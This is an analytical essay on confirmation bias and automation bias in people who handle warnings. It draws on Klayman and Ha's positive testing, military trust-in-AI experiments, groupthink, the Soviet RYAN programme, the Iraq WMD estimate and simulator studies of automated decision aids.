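In Wason's number task, people looked foolish because they kept testing triplets that fitted their own guess. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) call examining cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes" a positive test strategy. They argue that, under common conditions, this strategy is more likely than the alternative to show that a hypothesis is wrong.

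Suppose the bank has 100,000 accounts, of which thieves are using 100. An investigator suspects that the thieves are the people who copy files at night and then plug in a memory stick. This rule picks out 100 accounts, and 60 of them do belong to thieves. The investigator can test the rule in two ways:

- Open an account that fits the rule, to see whether its owner is innocent. The chance of finding a counterexample is 40 in 100, or 40%.
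- Open an account that does not fit, to see whether its owner is a thief. The chance is 40 in 99,900, or 0.04%.

The positive test is 999 times as likely to expose a fault in the rule. In general, when a rule picks out about as many cases as there are real ones,

chance that a positive test refutes the rule ÷ chance that a negative test refutes it = (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate.

Positive tests therefore have the advantage whenever the base rate is below 50%, and the advantage is very large when the base rate is very low. Klayman and Ha's examples of rare cases include stars with planets and people with schizophrenia. Someone looking for an exception to a theory of schizophrenia would do better to examine people who meet the theory's criteria than to search everyone else.

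The strategy fails when the rule is correct but too narrow. If everyone who copies files at night and plugs in a memory stick is a thief, but other thieves email themselves the files at lunchtime, every positive test will succeed and the investigator will never learn about the lunchtime thieves. Wason deliberately designed his task this way. The strategy can also be a poor choice when missed cases are the main concern. Klayman and Ha suggest that with a serious infectious disease, for example, it may be better to re-examine people who tested negative.

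Working through an alert queue is a series of positive tests of the detector, because analysts open only the cases in which it predicts a threat. In the screening example, 999 of those cases are false alarms, which is strong evidence that the detector flags too much, so the analysts have good reason to doubt its alerts. But the ten threats it missed never entered the queue, so the analysts' experience gives them no reason to assume that the people it didn't flag are safe.

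Klayman and Ha's calculation is about general rules, though, and an analyst with the clerk's alert wants to know about one person, so asking whether the clerk plugged in a memory stick is a positive test only in a looser sense. Even an efficient question doesn't help an analyst who explains away the answer.

A variation on Wason's task suggests how positive testing can work in the suspect's favour. Ryan Tweney and colleagues called the triplets that fitted the rule "DAX" and all the others "MED". People ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated the two names as separate hypotheses and tested each one positively. Similarly, an analyst who treats "backup program" as its own hypothesis, rather than just as "not theft", would look for a backup schedule.

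### The West Point experiment

Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is good enough to use. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both algorithm aversion and automation bias in 236 US Army cadets at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The public sample came from an earlier experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues liken that experiment's main finding to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

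Both groups did the same task, which was to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In each round they gave an answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, according to the description they were given, and could keep their answer or change it. In the remaining rounds they got no advice and could not change their answer. The instructions said that the adviser had been through extensive testing or that it was still being tested. Chance determined which adviser people got and whether the advice was right.

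Kahn and colleagues based their main results on the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

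At first glance, these results strongly support the view that people doubt machines too much. Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and the cadets' education seems to have protected them against only one of these errors.

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials counted, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3% and 18.2% are more useful because they come from a statistical model of the trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The plausible range is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

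More seriously, the figures for rejecting correct advice may count agreement with the AI as rejection. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included almost every such trial, although the paper describes selecting rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. Because the paper defines following advice as switching to match it, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

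A rough correction is possible. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, the cadets "rejected" its correct advice in 229 out of 258. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in these trials, they already had the right answer in about 199 of the 229 and had nothing to change. That leaves about 30 real refusals out of roughly 60 chances to correct a mistake. This is still a high rate, and the true number may be higher because the practice rounds had no time limit and nothing hidden. But 30 refusals against 20 cases of following wrong advice is a far smaller gap than the published 44.4% against 3.9%. The public got only 52% right in practice, and the same calculation gives about 300 refusals against 143 cases of following wrong advice. Neglecting the AI's advice may well be the more common error in this task, but the gap is much smaller than the one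 between the published percentages.

The refusals probably also had little to do with machines. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but their comparison of AI and human advice suggests confidence. Over all the rounds, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while the public did so 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. (The paper's summary table puts overall switching about twice as high, so the levels are uncertain.) People who disliked algorithms should have switched more often after human advice, but both groups switched slightly more often after AI advice, and neither difference was statistically significant. The description of the adviser did affect the cadets, who switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not.

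If the cadets were simply sticking to their first answers, the experiment may have measured confirmation bias in favour of their own judgment. They judged first and then saw the machine's answer, whereas an analyst usually sees an alert before forming an opinion. The same tendency that made a cadet keep a wrong answer could therefore make an analyst keep the alert's label. A result that looks like evidence of too much doubt would then fit the view that alerts steer analysts' searches.

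The comparison between the two groups also has weaknesses. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task hasn't changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI probably hasn't changed much. But the cadets were also better at the task, more often male and more often studying science or engineering, and they all came from one academy, while the public came from nine countries. The model adjusts for some of these factors, but Kahn and colleagues concede that it can't show that military training caused the difference in results. Only an experiment that assigned training at random could show that.

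### Israeli personnel and machine-suggested targets

Another military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), did find a preference for human sources. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real AI system that helps choose targets. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

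In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants in a study he conducted with colleagues were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

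This is better evidence of distrust of machines than the West Point result, because the researchers compared reactions to a machine with reactions to people. But it doesn't show that the distrust was a mistake. That would require knowing that the AI's recommendations were as good as the officers', or that people should have approved the strikes they declined. Asking an unfamiliar system for more detail is reasonable when a wrong "yes" could kill bystanders, and the reluctance went away once people got the detail, which suggests they were being careful for good reason.

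People may also choose differently in a war than in an experiment. Press reports said operators in Gaza approved some targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. Even if it was right, operators might have approved targets quickly because of orders or lack of time as much as because they trusted the system.

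Doubting a machine is also different from doubting a threat. The Israeli participants' doubts made them less likely to attack, but Kahn and colleagues describe a 1988 case in which doubt had the opposite effect. By their account, the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

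## The view that organisations make warnings confirm themselves

Suppose the bank's analyst reads the alert about the clerk, finds the backup schedule and concludes that nobody stole anything. Under the bank's rules, anyone who closes an alert must sign for it, and last year a colleague lost her job because she had closed an alert about a real theft. Nobody has ever got into trouble for referring an alert to the investigators. So the analyst refers it and writes in a note that the activity is consistent with data theft. The investigators treat the note as a second opinion on the alert.

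The false warning became more convincing even though this analyst reasoned well. People who blame organisations think that such cases are common and that teaching analysts to reason better would do little to prevent them.

A bank can build up a lot of false confidence this way. In the earlier screening example, 8.3% of alerts were real. If analysts refer every alert, but investigators assume that the analysts refer 90% of real threats and only 20% of false alarms, the investigators will put the chance that a referred case is real at 29%. If the investigators also pass everything on, and the head of security makes the same assumption about them, the head of security will put the chance at 65%. The true figure is still 8.3%, because a referral carries no information when everyone refers everything.

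The direction of the error depends on what the organisation punishes. If it punishes analysts more for needless checks than for missed thefts, they have a reason to neglect alerts instead. Either way, they may correctly judge how likely an alert is to be real.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

Colleagues can also discourage doubt without a written rule. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). One of his main cases was the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba and lost within three days. Janis wanted to know why President Kennedy's able advisers had approved such a poor plan. Fitzsimmons describes groupthink as an extremely rigid consensus that a group reaches by avoiding other points of view.

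In Janis's theory, the main condition for groupthink is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. The risk grows if the group is cut off from outsiders, its members have similar backgrounds, it has no set method for comparing options, or the leader announces a preference early. Stress also increases the risk, especially after a recent failure or when nobody can see a better option than the leader's.

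Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and assume their cause is moral. Together they explain away warnings, and they see their opponents in crude, hostile stereotypes. Those with doubts keep quiet, and the others mistake their silence for agreement. Members put pressure on anyone who objects, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group.

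Suppose six people at the bank meet to discuss the clerk, and four of them privately doubt the alert. The manager opens by saying that it looks like theft, and the two who believe it agree at once. Each doubter sees two colleagues agree and nobody object, concludes that no one else has doubts, and says nothing. The minutes record a unanimous decision, although most of the people in the room disagreed.

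Something similar happened before the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger, one of President Kennedy's advisers, opposed the invasion in memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for not speaking up. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had taken him aside and told him the decision was made and he should now help the president.

### Criticism of the theory

Experiments have given the theory mixed support. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams a crisis to resolve. Members knew one another in some teams and were strangers in others. She trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to push their own solution. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew one another made no clear difference, although cohesion is the central condition in Janis's theory.

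Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for Janis's theory of groupthink as a whole. Much of the apparent support came from case studies of famous disasters, written by people who already knew the outcome. Janis also included two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew those outcomes too. A historian who knows that a decision failed will easily see "collective rationalisation" in a discussion that would have passed for sensible planning if the decision had succeeded.

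The historical evidence has also changed since Janis wrote. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the decisions on the Bay of Pigs and the Vietnam War, using records the government had since released. He concluded that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had mostly been weighing the political damage each option might do them, which doesn't require a close-knit group.

The finding about leaders is probably the most useful one for a team handling alerts. A manager who opens the meeting by repeating the alert's label is acting like the leaders Flowers trained to push their own solution, and the team may discuss fewer alternatives as a result. Team members liking each other is much less of a concern.

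### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union's Operation RYAN may be the largest known example of an organisation collecting evidence for its own warning. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers about the programme in 1981. Its purpose was to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack, and its name is an acronym of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018) has published the text of Andropov's speeches.

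In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station a top-secret telegram that gave it a permanent assignment to uncover NATO's preparations for an attack and explained how to report the signs. Unredacted (2014), the Archive's blog, calls this telegram the most comprehensive account of the operation. It became public because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer at the station, was secretly working for British intelligence. According to CrimeReads, he carried it out of the embassy in his pocket.

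The list of signs grew long. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covers areas including political and military activity, civil defence and the behaviour of Western intelligence services. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Jones and his co-authors count 292 indicators, many of them concerning buildings in and around Washington, including the White House parking lot.

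Many of these signs were poor evidence. Officials might well work late before a nuclear attack, but they also work late for ordinary reasons, such as preparing a budget. The London telegram listed increased purchases of blood and higher prices paid to donors as signs for officers to watch for, but British donors are not paid.

A long list of indicators also produces alarms by chance. If each of 292 indicators had an independent 1% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, at least one would appear in 95% of ordinary months, and about three would appear per month on average.

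The KGB accepted such weak signs because it needed early warning. In instructions quoted by the Nuclear Museum, headquarters explained that the West kept much of its nuclear force ready to fire, so officers had to find the preparations before anyone gave the order to use it. But earlier signs tend to have more innocent explanations.

According to Gordievsky, officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more. Gordievsky called this a vicious circle, and Jones finds circular reasoning in the KGB documents that have since come to light. If Gordievsky is right, headquarters would have received a steady supply of worrying reports even if every officer was sceptical. It couldn't tell from the reports whether the officers believed them, which was the information it most needed.

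### The computer model

RYAN also included a computer program that compared Soviet strength with American strength, and the KGB set up a special unit to manage it. The program was supposed to warn Soviet leaders if their country had fallen so far behind that it might have to attack first. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a secret review that the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) completed in 1990.

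*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the board's description of the program. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including indicators reported by agents abroad. By 1984 the program put Soviet power at only 45% of American power.

To some extent, the computer may have turned officers' doubtful reports into a seemingly objective number for the leadership. But nobody has shown how much weight the agents' indicators carried among the 40,000 factors. The Soviet economy was also in real trouble, so a low score was not necessarily false. And the score measured only relative strength, so Soviet leaders had to judge for themselves whether the United States meant to attack.

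The board thought the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare, as quoted by Business Insider. If leaders trusted the score more than it deserved, that would be automation bias. The Soviets' East German allies were less impressed. Jones and colleagues cite a warning from Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Soviet computing plans tended not to be carried out.

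The model differs from an automated threat alert in that people collected the indicators and chose the weights, and no sensor detected anything. But its warning reached the people at the top in the same form as an alert, as a number, and they could not easily see the doubts behind it.

### How frightened Moscow was

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the release of nuclear weapons. Jones and colleagues list features that could have looked like real preparations. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, and a larger series of exercises that autumn had included flying 19,000 soldiers to Europe in radio silence.

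The Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions and grounded almost all its other aircraft for a week. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for US air forces in Europe, saw signs of the unusual activity and decided not to raise the alert level.

If Perroots had raised the alert level, Soviet commanders who suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack would have seen American forces going on alert in the middle of it. Americans would then have had even more Soviet activity to worry about. Each side's precautions would have confirmed the other's warning, although neither planned to start a war. The board thought that Perroots had made the right decision by instinct, without the information to justify it.

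Accounts differ on whether Soviet leaders were really that frightened. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that they saw no genuine danger of imminent war. The board called this conclusion overconfident and thought American analysts had made a grave mistake in assuming that Soviet leaders would believe in peaceful American intentions because Americans did. A CIA study (1997) also considered the fear closer to genuine than to propaganda.

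Some historians disagree. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used records from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYAN was still taking shape in 1983 and that Able Archer did not bring the world close to nuclear war. The KGB's catalogue dates from November 1984, a year after the exercise, which fits the first part of his argument. The National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, acknowledges that there is little Soviet evidence apart from Gordievsky's, although the documents it published in 2018 show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff.

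RYAN's routines continued into 1989, according to Jones, even though Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan had signed a treaty in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. This supports the idea that a warning programme can keep running when few people believe in the threat. It also means Soviet leaders could receive monthly reports on preparations for a nuclear attack and still make peace, so the collection rules did not determine what they believed.

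### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly stated in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no active programmes. No machine had raised the alarm, so the case shows how organisations treat a suspicion but not how people respond to automated alerts.

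The agencies wrote the estimate in under three weeks and did not send it to outside experts. One official later said that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee's staff tried to set aside postwar findings until they had finished reviewing the prewar material.

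The senators thought the main untested assumption was that Iraq still had active weapons programmes. The analysts had good reason to suspect this, because Iraq had built such weapons before 1991, lied about them, and obstructed the United Nations inspectors until they left in 1998. After that, the analysts looked for signs that the programmes had restarted, and the assumption shaped how they read most of what they found.

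| What the agencies learned | How analysts tended to read it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq bought equipment through front companies | Iraq was hiding purchases for weapons | Iraq bought ordinary goods the same way |
| Some human sources denied that Iraq had weapons programmes | The sources were lying or didn't know | The sources were right |
| Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no weapons work at a suspected biological site | Iraq had fooled inexperienced inspectors | There was no weapons work there |
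| Direct evidence of programmes was scarce | Iraq was good at concealment | There was little to conceal |

With these readings, almost nothing could count against the assumption. The assumption also affected what the agencies collected. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the officers who ran human sources had instructions to find out how many of the weapons Iraq had and where it hid them, but not whether it had any. The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate, but did not use them.

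The senators called it "layering" when analysts built one judgment on another without passing on the doubts. Analysts thought that a certain kind of tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely because of such trucks, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From this they judged that Iraq had resumed production and held as much as 500 tons of chemical agents. Readers of the estimate saw only this final judgment. If each of the three steps had been 70% likely given the one before, the whole chain would have had a 34% chance of being right.

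A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that American satellites had started photographing the suspected sites more often, and that analysts had not realised this alone could explain the increase in truck activity they were seeing. If a truck visits a site one day in ten, photographs on 20 days will show it about twice and photographs on 40 days about four times. The agencies' suspicion may therefore have led them to take more photographs, which then made them more suspicious. This is the clearest self-validating warning in the Iraq case. Better reasoning about each photograph would not have exposed it, because the analysts needed to be told that the satellite schedule had changed.

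A second case of circular reasoning involved an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, reports that some of the CIA officers responsible for vetting sources left it to the analysts to judge whether his information fitted the other evidence, and that many analysts did not know the officers were relying on them for this. A source whose story fits the prevailing view looks reliable, and his reliability then seems to support the view. Curveball may have made his story fit by searching the internet.

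### What the inquiries said about pressure

The Senate Intelligence Committee explicitly blamed groupthink, accusing the agencies of examining few alternatives, gathering information selectively, pressing colleagues to conform and rationalising collectively. One of its examples was a study of aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. CIA contractors completed the study in one day, using only information the CIA had given them.

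The committee separately accused the CIA of abusing its position among the agencies. The CIA had run its own tests on the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy, whose experts doubted that the tubes were for enrichment. A CIA analyst explained, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations, although its members disagreed about whether analysts had come under pressure (CNN, 2004). The Silberman-Robb Commission also found that nobody had changed a judgment under political pressure. It added that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism and had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

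In Britain, Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion, but it did find a tendency to overreact to past mistakes. This risked turning worst-case estimates into the accepted view once their caveats were dropped. The claim that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes lost one such caveat. Jervis explains that the claim concerned short-range battlefield weapons, but Tony Blair left the impression that they could reach the whole region. Butler concluded that the officials should not have included the claim without saying what they believed it referred to.

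### Jervis's reply

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought groupthink explained little of this. He had led a small team that studied the failure for the government and had chaired a CIA panel on declassification, so he was partly an insider. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, he points out that Janis's theory is about small, close-knit groups. Many of the people working on Iraq worked alone, or in large groups whose membership kept changing. They also argued fiercely about the tubes and about whether Iraq's small drones were meant to spread germs.

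Jervis accepts that the committee was using the word "groupthink" loosely, for a general pressure to agree. But people often agree because the evidence is good, and he suspects that agreement is just as common in intelligence successes as in failures. Investigators who look only at failures can't tell whether agreement caused them.

Jervis's own explanation is that the conclusion was plausible. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, had the money and the scientists to rebuild his programmes, and behaved as if he had something to hide. In fact, he apparently wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe that he had the weapons, while trying to persuade the United Nations that he didn't. Jervis argues that the analysts were entitled to read ambiguous evidence in the light of Saddam's history. Intercepted orders to remove traces of forbidden weapons, for example, would mean something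 different if they came from Canada.

He concludes that analysts who had made no mistakes would still have thought that Iraq probably had active programmes, but with much less certainty. The Iowa experiment had a similar result on a small scale. Its participants mostly agreed on which conclusion the evidence supported but differed over how strongly.

Comparisons with other cases support him. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had the programmes. American analysts resisted strong pressure to say that Iraq was working closely with al-Qaeda, which suggests they did not simply write what the administration wanted to hear.

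The comparison with foreign services is weaker than it looks because the services were not independent of one another. The Americans got Curveball's reports from German intelligence. *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (Jervis, 2006) itself cites French president Jacques Chirac's remark that intelligence services tend to "intoxicate each other". If they did, the agreement among governments was partly the same problem on a larger scale.

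*Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, objects that intelligence failures unaffected by White House pressure can't be blamed for the decision to invade. Jervis largely agrees, since he doubts that any honest reading of the intelligence would have changed the decision. The more relevant dispute here is about the analysts' judgments, and Jervis concedes that the political climate encouraged too much certainty and discouraged anyone from reopening the question.

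The American and British agencies should have reconsidered their estimates of Iraq's weapons in the winter of 2002–03, when the inspectors were back in the country and finding nothing, but neither revised them. Jervis thinks many officers had stopped examining the evidence carefully because they could see the invasion was coming. When one CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims, his boss replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

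That reply is good evidence that incentives influenced at least one manager more than the evidence did. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, calls his explanation for the agencies as a whole a conjecture and still lists the lack of a reassessment among the puzzles of the case. The analysts may have had a simpler reason not to reassess. They expected Iraq to deceive the inspectors, so they expected the inspectors to find empty buildings.

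## Do people skip the check, search one-sidedly, or discount what they find?

The analysts who expected Iraq to deceive the inspectors knew about the empty buildings and explained them away. Somebody who accepts a false alert may never notice the evidence against it. Suppose four analysts at the bank each handle the alert about the clerk, and all four wrongly report a theft. The first has a long queue and opens no records. The second opens only the three records most likely to make the clerk look guilty. The third sees that the files went to the bank's own archive server, but decides that a clever thief would have arranged that. The fourth glances at the server record and a minute later can't remember what was in it.

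Their manager sees the same mistake four times, but no single remedy would fix all four cases. Faster checks might help the analyst who opened nothing, but not the one who explained the server away, who already had the evidence and needed to weigh it better. A list of records to open might help the one-sided searcher, but the inattentive analyst could open every record on it and still notice nothing.

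Searching one-sidedly and explaining away the findings are confirmation bias, but skipping the check is not. Explaining away the findings can also be automation bias if the analyst was deferring to the software.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, draw part of this distinction. They call automation bias weak when people follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence they could easily have seen, and strong when people know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and the strong form to deferring to an authority. Analysts who search one-sidedly are hard to place in this scheme, because they consult some evidence but would still count as weakly biased, along with colleagues who check nothing.

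### Recording what people open

All four analysts gave the same final answer, so researchers who record only answers can't tell them apart. To track how participants search, researchers can hide each piece of information until a participant clicks on it, and log the clicks. They work out beforehand which items a participant would need to open to discover that a warning is wrong. Anyone who accepts the warning without opening all of those items has skipped part of the check.

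A complete log of what a participant checked doesn't prove that they took any of it in. Researchers can test this by stopping the task at the moment of decision and asking the participant what the readings were. A participant who can report the contrary reading but still accepted the warning has discounted that reading.

One-sided search is the hardest of the three to detect. Researchers have to let participants choose between items that would fit the warning whether or not it is true and items that would expose a false warning, then show that people who have received a warning prefer the first kind. Counting the items people open isn't enough, because someone who opened half of them may have picked them to suit the warning or may have run out of time.

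### The engine fire

Writers on automation bias often start with a flight simulator experiment in which crews had to shut down an engine. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one, and crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist advised it, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. If those figures are right, the automated checklist tripled the error rate, but a third of the errors might have happened with a paper checklist too.

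The percentages come from that later account. Mosier and colleagues give no figures in their abstract. They warn that if a checklist tells crews what state the aircraft is in, crews will rely on it instead of the instruments and gather less information, which sounds like skipping the check. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the pilots disregarded contradictory cockpit indicators, which sounds more like discounting. The 75% figure fits either description because it counts only the crews' final choice.

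### A monitoring aid with known faults

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The study used 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's report to NASA gives detailed results for what is probably the same experiment, since the number of students and the design match.

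Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. The student also had to respond to certain events, for example by pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events to half the students. It failed to announce six of them, and six other times it gave a wrong instruction, such as telling the student to respond to a gauge in its normal range. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

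On average, the students obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and one student obeyed none. The students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy but still followed it when it was wrong. They estimated that it gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it made more mistakes tended to obey fewer wrong instructions, while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to obey more.

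In the abstract of their 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues state that people without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA report, they did so only on the events that the aid got wrong. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. Following the aid without checking the gauge worked fairly well, although glancing at the gauge first would have worked better.

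The experiment can't show why some students obeyed a wrong instruction. The gauges and map were always on the screen, so students didn't have to click to see them, and the researchers scored only the students' responses. Students who obeyed may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without noticing what it showed, or may have trusted the aid more than the gauge.

Skitka's group tried to explain such results in a later paper, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues. In the group's earlier work, believing that computers make better decisions had strongly predicted obedience, but the contrary data were in plain view. The group argued that when information is harder to obtain, attention and effort matter much more than belief in the computer. If so, a threat analyst's faith in the software should matter most when the evidence is already on the screen, and workload when the analyst has to fetch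 it.

### The Berlin life-support simulations

Dietrich Manzey, who later led the chemical plant experiments, and his colleagues in Berlin used a simulation that did record the search. Participants supervised a remote space capsule's life-support system, which normally controlled the oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself. When something broke, a master alarm came on and an automated aid named the fault, such as a leaking valve. The participant then had to send the right repair order.

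Each tank level, flow reading and history graph stayed hidden until the participant clicked it, and then appeared for ten seconds. For most faults, participants needed only two to four readings to tell whether the aid's diagnosis was right. For the most complex faults, they also had to try some controls and watch the effect. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

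Bahner and colleagues published two studies using this task in 2008. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one study and 75% in the other. Most participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had not fully checked it. Only a minority of those who had opened all the necessary readings made the error, which suggests that the main problem was skipped checks.

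Manzey and colleagues then ran two experiments, and the first complicated this conclusion. They trained 56 engineering students in a four-and-a-half-hour session and tested their knowledge of the faults. On the second day, 14 students worked without the aid and 42 used one of three versions of it. The researchers told the 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they must check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly during the experiment and then got one wrong.

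Of the 42 students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to diagnose. The three versions of the aid ranged from only naming the fault to carrying out the whole repair once the user agreed, but the number of errors didn't differ significantly between them.

Of the 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed and seven had left part of the check undone. When the diagnoses were reliable, the students had opened about 94% of the necessary readings on average. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without harming their diagnoses.

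The students also skipped more steps when checking took more work. They completed about 98% of the necessary steps for faults that required two readings, 93% for those that required three or four, and 91% for those that also required trying out the controls. The drop on the hardest faults was greatest among those whose aid carried out the repair for them.

The time students spent on each reading gave a clue about the 11 complete checkers. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down when the readings didn't fit it, while those who missed it went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that these students had probably looked at the readings without taking them in. They thought discounting and confirmation bias were unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. But somebody sure of a diagnosis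 might also spend little time on a reading that contradicts it, and the researchers acknowledged that the data didn't settle the matter.

### Eleven people who followed the wrong diagnosis

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students the most automated version of the aid. The aid's final diagnosis was wrong. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and what those readings showed.

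Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Nine were among the 44 who had never seen the aid fail before, and two were among the 44 for whom it had failed once at the start of the session. Whether the aid had been right five or twenty times before the final failure made no significant difference.

| What went wrong | Students | What the log and questionnaire showed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | 6 | They did not open all the necessary readings |
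| Looking without taking in | 4 | They opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they had seen |
| Active discounting | 1 | This student opened all the necessary readings, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway |

The student who discounted the evidence gave no clear reason. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis forgot any of the readings they had opened, so poor recall was much more common among those who checked fully and still made the mistake.

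Only one of the 11 students knew about the contrary evidence and overrode it, but the sample is too small to show that confirmation bias plays little part in this error. If these students were a random sample of people who make the error, the true share who discount contrary evidence could be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%.

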